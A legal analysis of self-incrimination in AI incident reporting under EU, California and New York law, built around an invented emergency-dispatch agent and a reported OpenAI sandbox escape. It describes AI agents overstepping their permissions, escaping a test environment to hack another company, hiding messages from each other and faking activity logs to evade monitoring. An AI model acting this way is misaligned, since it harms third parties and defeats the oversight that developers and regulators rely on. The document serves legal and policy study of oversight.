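# Self-incrimination and AI incident reports under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

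## The four reporting regimes and how a report can count against its author

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or behaved in certain dangerous ways. The European Union, California and New York each have a law requiring it of some developers. The EU's requirement comes from the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail for developers of the most capable models. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

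A company that has to report an AI incident may well be at fault for it, and the officials who read the report may have the power to punish the company or may pass the report to someone who does. Lawyers call this problem self-incrimination, or giving evidence against oneself. Legislators can reduce it by limiting how officials and courts may use a report, and these limits affect whether a developer that reports an incident ends up better or worse off than one that keeps quiet.

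### An invented incident

Larkfield, a fictional company, has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million last year, which makes it a "large frontier developer" in California and New York. In January 2028 it starts selling an agent, built on that model, that sorts emergency calls for ambulance services in Europe and the United States. Both states require Larkfield to publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework. In its framework, Larkfield promises that a separate monitoring program will check every action the agent takes and halt the agent when it exceeds its permissions.

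On 3 March an engineer switches the monitor off to test response times, and nobody switches it back on. On 20 March the agent gets past a restriction, takes over the dispatch queue and closes several calls it has classed as duplicates. One caller in Ghent and another in Sacramento wait for hours and suffer permanent injuries. Larkfield's staff work this out from the logs two days later.

If the event is reportable under every regime, as a "serious incident" in the EU and a "critical safety incident" in California and New York, Larkfield must now write to several authorities. An honest account will have to include the fact that the monitor was off for seventeen days, which Larkfield's lawyers would rather not put in writing.

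### Warning, learning and evidence

Officials can use Larkfield's report as a warning, telling the ambulance services to disconnect the agent and asking other developers whether their own monitors are running. California's legislature gave this reason for the duty, finding that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws).

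Reports also show which mistakes are common across the industry. If five developers each report a forgotten monitor, the problem is an industry habit rather than one developer's accident, and somebody should write a standard. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and must include any changes to the law that the responsible office recommends.

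A report is also evidence, and the EU is the more open about this. The European Commission's notice on draft reporting guidance, *AI Act* (2025), lists accountability among the aims of the reporting duty, along with early detection of risks, quick action and public trust. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) found that the draft guidance itself also pairs early warning with accountability.

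These uses conflict in practice. A useful warning comes early, so it contains many guesses. EU law lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, and both states accept amended reports. Suppose Larkfield's first report blames a software update and its second blames the monitor. An engineer would consider that normal progress, but an investigator with both versions may think the company changed its story. Learning from an incident also requires detailed causes, such as why one engineer could switch off the monitor alone and why no alarm sounded, and those same details would prove carelessness in court. A company that expects a judge to read its report therefore has a strong incentive to send the shortest text that satisfies the law.

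### Who must report, to whom, and from when

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, so the four instruments take up five rows.

| Instrument | Who must report | To whom | Who can punish | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for providers it alone supervises | National authorities, or the AI Office for those same providers | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
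| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office | European Commission | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Code of practice | Companies that signed its safety and security chapter | AI Office | Nobody for the code as such; the Commission for the Article 55 duty behind it | As for Article 55 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | California's attorney general | January 2026 |
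| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New York's attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive fields such as employment and education, or inside products that already fall under EU safety law. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products. Stand-alone systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. The online copy of the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu,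 *Article 73*, still gives the original start date of 2 August 2026.

According to the client alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement to December 2027 covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections. The likelier reading is therefore that nobody owes an Article 73 report before December 2027. This is an inference from the structure of the act, and a provider that has a serious incident before then should take legal advice.

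The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now exclusively supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It receives the serious-incident reports for these systems. Larkfield built its agent on its own model, so its report about the caller in Ghent would probably go to the AI Office, not a Belgian authority.

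Larkfield would report to the same office a second time, because it also provides the model. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission. A model has systemic risk if its very advanced capabilities could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to the summary of the Commission's definition in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025). The reporting duty for these models is older than the one for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

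Providers can meet these rules by following the code of practice or by other means. Signatories to the code report in stages. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists initial deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is over. Larkfield would therefore produce a series of written statements, and others could compare each one with the last.

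In California and New York, one office receives incident reports and another punishes violations. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (reporting section reproduced by CounselStack). Only the attorney general can bring an enforcement action (McGuireWoods, 2025).

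New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which has already opened its portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) adds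 that her office has encouraged complaints from AI industry employees. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report only from large ones.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

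### Reporting violations and underlying violations

Larkfield can break the law in two ways, and most confusion about "being punished for reporting" comes from mixing them up. It commits a reporting violation if it reports late, reports falsely or does not report at all. An underlying violation is a breach of some other duty, which the report brings to light. Larkfield commits one if it leaves the monitor off, contrary to its published framework. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act covers both kinds in a single sentence, under which the attorney general may seek a penalty if a large frontier developer "fails to report an incident" or fails to comply with its own framework.

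A prompt, truthful report prevents a reporting violation but doesn't cure the underlying violation, and it may alert the attorney general to it. If Larkfield doesn't report, it adds a reporting violation but may keep the underlying one hidden. A report that describes the injuries but omits the monitor could expose Larkfield to liability for both violations, depending on whether the omission makes the report false.

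The underlying violation can be of a different law from the one that requires the report. Section 1424 of the RAISE Act leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so the injured callers can sue under ordinary law even though the act gives them no claim of its own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on other laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. His office alleged a public nuisance and a violation of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The case does not test what happens to a filed incident report, because SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported two months earlier in *California’s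 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, so people can ask why the isolation was weaker before. A company that files a frank report to an authority runs the same risk.

### Five protections a law could give

Legislators who want frank reports can offer the reporter several kinds of protection, which vary greatly in strength. People who call a report "protected" often mean only the weakest kind.

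A confidentiality rule keeps the report from the public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page with California's reporting portal, invites confidential submissions. Under such a rule, a journalist or competitor cannot get Larkfield's report by asking the agency for it, which protects Larkfield's reputation and trade secrets. The rule protects Larkfield much less in court. The lawyer for the caller in Sacramento cannot get the report from the agency either, but she can still sue and ask the court to order Larkfield to hand over its own copy, unless the rule covers that too. The attorney general can read the report if the receiving office passes it on.

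A non-admission clause states that filing does not concede fault. It matters because reporters have to characterize the event in legal terms. Both states' reporting channels must request the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so Larkfield has to explain why it thinks it lost control of its model. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between system and harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one, so even the timing of a report can look like a concession about causation. With the clause, Larkfield can file on time and still argue later that a delayed ambulance, not its agent, caused the injury. The clause does not stop anyone entitled to use the report from citing the facts in it, such as the monitor being off.

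Mitigation credit applies at the penalty stage. If New York's attorney general proves that Larkfield broke its framework, Larkfield pays a smaller penalty because it reported the incident. The credit is more useful as an incentive if Larkfield knows its size in advance. Its board can weigh a fixed reduction when deciding whether to report, but the possibility that an official might be lenient is hard to weigh under a 72-hour deadline. Credit against a public fine also doesn't reduce the callers' claims for damages.

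Under a use restriction, by contrast, the authority or the court may not use the report as evidence against Larkfield at all. Prosecutors would have to prove by other means that the monitor was off. Larkfield's engineers could then write down early guesses, including wrong ones, without fear that somebody would quote them. California and New York could create part of such a restriction by barring the receiving office from passing the report to the attorney general. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports on general-purpose models and supervises their providers, so its staff would have to disregard what they had already read, or the Commission would have to assign different people to read reports and to prepare fines.

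A plain use restriction keeps the report itself out of the case, but it does not stop the authority from using the report to find other evidence. An official who reads that the monitor was off from 3 to 20 March can demand the logs for that period and build an equally strong case without the report. Only a bar on derivative use, meaning the use of other evidence that the authority found because of the report, prevents this. Under such a bar, the authority could not use the logs either, unless it could point to a source of its own, such as a whistleblower or a complaint from the ambulance service. Both states' reporting channels are open to the public, so an independent source is quite possible. The bar would also cover the internal records that careful developers keep to prove that they reported on time. National Law Review advises them to record when facts became known and who assessed the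 event, and an investigator who has read the report knows to ask for those records.

The bar on derivative use is also the protection with the greatest downside for the public. A developer that knows of a serious breach could report it quickly to put the evidence out of reach, and the authority would then have to show, perhaps years later, where each document came from. Whether the bar is justified depends largely on how many incidents officials would discover without a report. If they would find almost none, they lose only evidence they would never have had, but if they would find most of them anyway, the bar sacrifices good cases for little benefit.

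The value of each of the five protections also depends on whom it binds and which violations it covers. None of them makes much sense as protection for a false report, though it might make sense to give credit to a company that corrects its own late report. A restriction on New York's attorney general does not bind the callers' lawyers or authorities in California or the EU. Larkfield is reporting one event to all of these places, and if its lawyers cannot be sure that a report will stay where they sent it, they will draft every version as if it were going to the place with the least protection.

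## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Larkfield's lawyers must first decide whether the law requires a report. In California and New York they would compare the event with a closed list of four kinds of incident. In the EU they would ask what harm it led to. They also have to work out when the reporting period began, which depends on what Larkfield's staff knew and when.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

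California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI). The full wording is in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. The short names below are not in the statute.

- Weight theft: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
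- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

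A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

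The reporting thresholds are very uneven. A developer's loss of control of its model is reportable if it causes even one broken arm, but if nobody is hurt, it is not reportable as a loss of control, however far the model gets. An autonomous cyberattack that does $900 million in damage and injures nobody is not reportable either, unless the model also deceived its developer.

For Larkfield, loss of control is the obvious candidate, since the caller in Sacramento suffered a permanent injury. But the RAISE Act does not define "loss of control". A cautious lawyer could argue that Larkfield could have shut the agent down at any moment, so forgetting to turn on a monitor was carelessness rather than loss of control, or that the caller's illness caused the injury, not the agent. Either argument would be enough, because an event must meet every element to be on the list.

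A developer that reports a doubtful event to be safe must explain in writing why it qualifies, and also risks the report becoming public. The exemption from public-records law covers "a report of a critical safety incident", so if the event turns out not to be one, a journalist could argue that the exemption does not apply. California's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, encourages developers to voluntarily report incidents with smaller models, but does not similarly encourage them to report doubtful cases.

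Arnold and Llerena object that these conditions depend on information that reporting is supposed to produce. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater danger, until somebody has investigated.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, is serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

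- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody has to have lost control of anything, and one seriously injured person is enough.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, explains how it reads these words. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the draft is the best available indication of how officials will apply the article. It asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the malfunction. Indirect causes count, so if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the provider has a serious incident. Harm to health is serious if it puts someone in hospital or impairs a body function,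 even temporarily. Damage to property is not serious unless it exceeds 5% of the purchase price.

The Commission's draft interprets the reporting duty more narrowly for fundamental rights. Article 3(49) does not require that an infringement be "serious", but the draft limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. The draft also leaves out harm caused by users' own unexpected errors.

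Under these rules Larkfield has much less to argue about. The caller in Ghent suffered serious harm, and the remaining dispute is the medical question of whether a prompt ambulance would probably have prevented the injury. The Commission's test is likelihood, so Larkfield could have to report without being certain.

The draft does not cover general-purpose models, for which the code of practice is the main guide. Measure 9.3 of the code lists the same kinds of harm as the AI Act and adds "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. But the code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over the code's own terms, so a signatory's lawyer could argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49), and that Measure 9.3 just shortens the deadline in such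 cases. No court has decided the point, but treating a serious breach as reportable in itself fits the wording better, since the measure lists breaches separately from deaths and property damage.

### What starts each clock

Larkfield's staff understood what had happened on 22 March 2028. Counting from that day gives these deadlines.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Larkfield's deadline |
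|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | 25 March |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 6 April |
| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 23 March, if the agent is still running |
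| Code of practice | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 6 April, or 24 March if the disruption of dispatch counts |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 6 April, or 24 March as above |

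A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

The EU periods are outer limits. A report under Article 73 is due as soon as a causal link is likely, and one under Article 55 is due "without undue delay", so a company that has all the relevant facts on the first day and files on the fifteenth may still be late.

In California's statute, "discovering" could mean discovering the event or discovering that the event is a critical safety incident. On the second reading, a company whose lawyers spend three weeks debating whether the event meets the definition would have three more weeks to report it. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which would have put Larkfield's deadline at 4 April, but the statute's wording governs.

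New York's reasonable-belief test partly closes this gap by starting the 72-hour clock even if nobody at the company formally decides anything. But the belief must be that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, so disputes about loss of control and causation can also be disputes about when the clock started. The state's new AI office can make rules to implement the act, which could settle some of these disputes.

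Under the code, lawyers have less room for delay, because awareness that the model was involved is a question of fact. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, a provider should file an initial report if it cannot tell after two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. Larkfield would probably be in this position on 24 March. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include wrecked equipment and records that nobody can restore, and Larkfield might not yet know whether it could recover the closed calls.

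### What staff knew, and when

All of these deadlines depend on when someone knew, so an authority that suspects a late report will want chat messages, alert tickets and meeting notes. Suppose a Larkfield engineer wrote to a colleague on the evening of 20 March, "Is the agent closing real calls?", and nobody followed up for two days. New York's attorney general could argue that the 72 hours began with that message. The RAISE Act and SB 53 do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, and a junior engineer's worry is different from a finding by the safety team.

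Larkfield can't solve the problem by keeping no records, because the code requires signatories to keep relevant documentation for at least five years. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters a system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The Commission's draft counts changes to log files and to the configuration of affected components as such alterations. If Larkfield's engineers want to experiment with the monitor to find out what went wrong, they may have to inform the authorities first.

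A company can also avoid knowledge by not looking for incidents. Signatories to the code promise to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for them. In both states, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so a company that stops looking may break its framework and commit an underlying violation. Looking can also turn up old events. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had got into other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In a state where the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that does such a review has a new deadline for each qualifying event it finds.

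Companies disclose little about how they decide whether to report an event. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI developers, looked for public serious-incident reporting frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal protocols with "escalation thresholds". These thresholds would be useful to an investigator because they record which facts the company considered serious before an incident.

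### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented real case, and it shows how much depends on which date counts as the start. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

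Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI wrote to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes what followed. On 19 July OpenAI linked an intrusion in its own network to its evaluation. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that its own agents were the attackers. It told the public the next day.

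| If the clock started on | New York, had the act been in force | Code of practice, cybersecurity breach | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 19 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The 27 June row matters only if the agents' earlier behavior was itself reportable, because the attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet. If that behavior was reportable, New York's office and the AI Office would have had a warning more than a week before the attack, and California's deadline would have fallen during the attack.

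The dates come largely from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, in which the company conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. In the November lawsuit, whose claims no court has tested, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. The state served an investigative subpoena in September, and in its complaint it describes the company's answers as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

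Outside researchers have not settled what OpenAI knew either. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated at OpenAI's request but agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew and when, according to Pho's article for Mission Local. The article gives the study period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the late-May observations.

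### Whether the attack met the definitions

Both states' laws cover models that a company uses only internally, so it doesn't matter under them that the model mainly responsible was, according to OpenAI, a research model it never meant to release. The obstacle to requiring a report is that the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the categories of weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control. The same is true of many other incidents. The attorney general's office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but none of those would be reportable as loss of control unless it caused an injury.

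That leaves deception, which has three elements in dispute. One is whether the agents used deceptive techniques. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew if the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR report later resolved much of this uncertainty. It found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

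The law's exception for evaluations covers those designed to elicit the *deceptive* behavior, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore seems too broad in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the requirement that the behavior occur outside such an evaluation is arguably met.

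The hardest element to judge is whether the event materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider a hack with no injuries a long way from one that kills dozens. But the statute defines catastrophic risk partly by kinds of conduct that include an autonomous cyberattack and escape from a developer's control, and the agents did both. An attorney general would also quote OpenAI's public description of the attack to argue against a narrow reading. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company called the attack evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

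California's officials have taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reports. METR published its findings about the faked logs sixteen days later. It is not known whether those findings would change the office's answer. It is also not known when OpenAI learned about the logs, a discovery that could have started a later reporting period.

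The wording of the EU code fits better. OpenAI signed it, and agents that ran code on 41 of another company's production servers committed a serious cybersecurity breach by any ordinary meaning. OpenAI's lawyers could make the glossary argument, since the attack led to no death, no injury and no clear property damage. They could also argue that duties under Article 55 begin only once a provider places a model on the market, a gap that TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

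The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that specialists therefore doubt the act covers incidents during testing, but that a Commission official argued it can if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The code partly supports the official, since signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if it was already on the EU market, the exemption for unreleased models would not cover its role.

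### What companies have filed

Nobody has published a formal EU report on the Hugging Face attack. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally" before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Since OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and went public on 21 July, it must have contacted the Commission within about a day, well before the code's deadline. It is unclear whether such a briefing satisfies the code. The Commission later found the companies' voluntary information insufficient and asked both for details, Hardwareluxx reports, but it has not found a breach.

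The only filing that the Commission has confirmed concerns a less harmful event. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board, making 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Outside researchers discovered the activity. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September, and its leadership had known for weeks, according to TNW. If the code's five-day period applied and began when the leadership found out, it had expired before the public learned of the incident. But the event involved no theft or measurable harm, so it may not have been reportable, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty, if any, the report was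 meant to fulfil.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, KQED reports, but there is no public sign that it filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services. The office keeps such reports confidential, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't file one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the office's first yearly summary contains no incidents, outsiders won't know whether none qualified or whether the companies' lawyers read the definition as narrowly as they could.

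## Writing the report: what must be stated, disclaimers and false statements

If Larkfield reports the event in California or New York, its staff could do so on one page, but in the EU they would end up writing something close to a full investigation report, in instalments.

| Subject | California and New York | Code of practice | Draft template for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Date of the incident | Start and end, or best approximations | Incident, detection, and the day the company knew it was reportable |
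| What happened | A short and plain statement | Harm, victims, chain of events, model involved | What went wrong, effects, likely causality |
| Legal basis | Reasons the incident qualifies | No separate item | Choice of harm from a list |
| Internal use | Whether it played a part | No item | No item |
| Causes | No item | Root-cause analysis, including failed safeguards | Preliminary conclusions, then root causes |
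| Earlier warnings | No item | Patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | No item |
| Response | No item | Measures taken or planned, advice to authorities | Measures taken, further investigations, state of the risk assessment |
| Non-admission clause | None in either statute | Recital (j) | Disclaimer at the end |

### The state forms

The four points are the same in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and in New York's act. The answer about internal use can count against a developer, because both states also require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a developer answers yes, the office can check those summaries to see whether the developer had foreseen the danger.

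Giving the reasons an incident qualifies is much riskier. Suppose one of Larkfield's models had faked its activity logs to escape the company's monitoring. To explain why this is reportable, Larkfield would have to go through the elements of the definition, writing that its model deceived it, that the deception defeated its controls, and that the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. An attorney general could quote those statements in a complaint and check them against the commitments in Larkfield's framework, which must describe how the company manages the risk of a model getting around oversight.

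Reporting a catastrophic harm is even more damaging to the developer, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a *foreseeable* risk to which the developer's work materially contributes. A developer that reports such a risk coming true has therefore stated in writing that the harm was foreseeable and that its work contributed to it. An injured person who sues for negligence usually has to prove both.

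For the caller in Sacramento, Larkfield would have to explain within 72 hours why it thinks it lost control of the agent and why this caused her injury. New York's reasonable-belief test lets it limit the concession, because it can truthfully write that it holds such a belief, list the facts behind it, and add that it is still investigating. This gives the required explanation without presenting a belief as a finding. In California the duty runs from "discovering" the incident, which suits cautious wording less well, though the section does not require certainty.

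Neither state requires the developer to give a cause. Larkfield could describe the agent closing emergency calls and a caller suffering injury, not mention the monitor, and arguably still have a complete report. It could not write that the agent "evaded our monitoring", because there was no monitoring on 20 March.

### The EU forms

The code of practice leaves much less room. Measure 9.2 of the safety chapter, in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists nine items. Larkfield's first report would have to cover seven of them:

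- the dates of the incident
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- what Larkfield has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring can follow later. But Larkfield's lawyers cannot postpone mentioning the monitor by treating it as a root cause, because the engineer's decision to switch it off on 3 March is part of the chain of events, and Larkfield's staff knew about it by 22 March. A signatory that lacks some of the information must record the gap in its report, but it can do so only for things it does not know.

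The root-cause analysis has to cover the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The remaining item, patterns from monitoring, includes near misses, which the code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Suppose that in January the agent had closed two genuine calls and a dispatcher had noticed and reopened them. These near misses may be the most damaging facts in the file, because they show that Larkfield had a warning. The code allows aggregate data, so Larkfield could give a number and a period without describing each case. But signatories must reassess their safety framework when near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable, and an official who sees the number will ask whether Larkfield did so in January.

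Signatories may redact only what other EU law requires them to redact, which would probably include the callers' personal details. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets in the documents they publish, but this right does not cover incident reports, which developers send to the office and do not publish.

Larkfield's promises about future measures also matter. When the Commission confirmed OpenAI's report on the German wiki, its spokesman said companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. If Larkfield writes that from May no single employee will be able to switch off the monitor, the AI Office can check in June whether that is true. The code softens this a little, since signatories recognize that officials will treat information about future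 plans as subject to change.

The Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, also contains some traps for the provider. The provider must enter both the date it detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable, so anyone can calculate how long it deliberated. It must also indicate whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and, if so, whether the assessment is still adequate. By answering "no", the provider concedes that the assessment was wrong, but "yes" may look complacent when someone has just suffered a permanent injury. Another field covers reports under other laws, so the authority learns that other accounts of the incident exist.

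The template makes one concession to cautious reporters by letting a provider file an initial report and later close the case with a final report marked "non-reportable", giving its reasons. Larkfield could report on the last day allowed and, if the doctors then told it that the delay did no harm, say so in its final report. California and New York have no equivalent. A developer there could send an amended report explaining that the event did not qualify, but neither statute specifies what happens to the original report.

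### What a non-admission clause does

In recital (j) of the code's safety chapter, signatories recognize that "the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Larkfield can cite this if an official argues that filing such a report amounts to a confession.

But an official would rarely need that argument, because the facts in the report stay usable and show that Larkfield broke its published framework. Besides disclaiming wrongdoing, the recital explains that signatories should record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because logs disappear quickly. The records a company keeps for this reason could later be used to prove its wrongdoing.

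The wording is also weak because only the *signatories* do the recognizing. They are companies that signed a voluntary code, and neither a court in Ghent nor the injured caller is among them.

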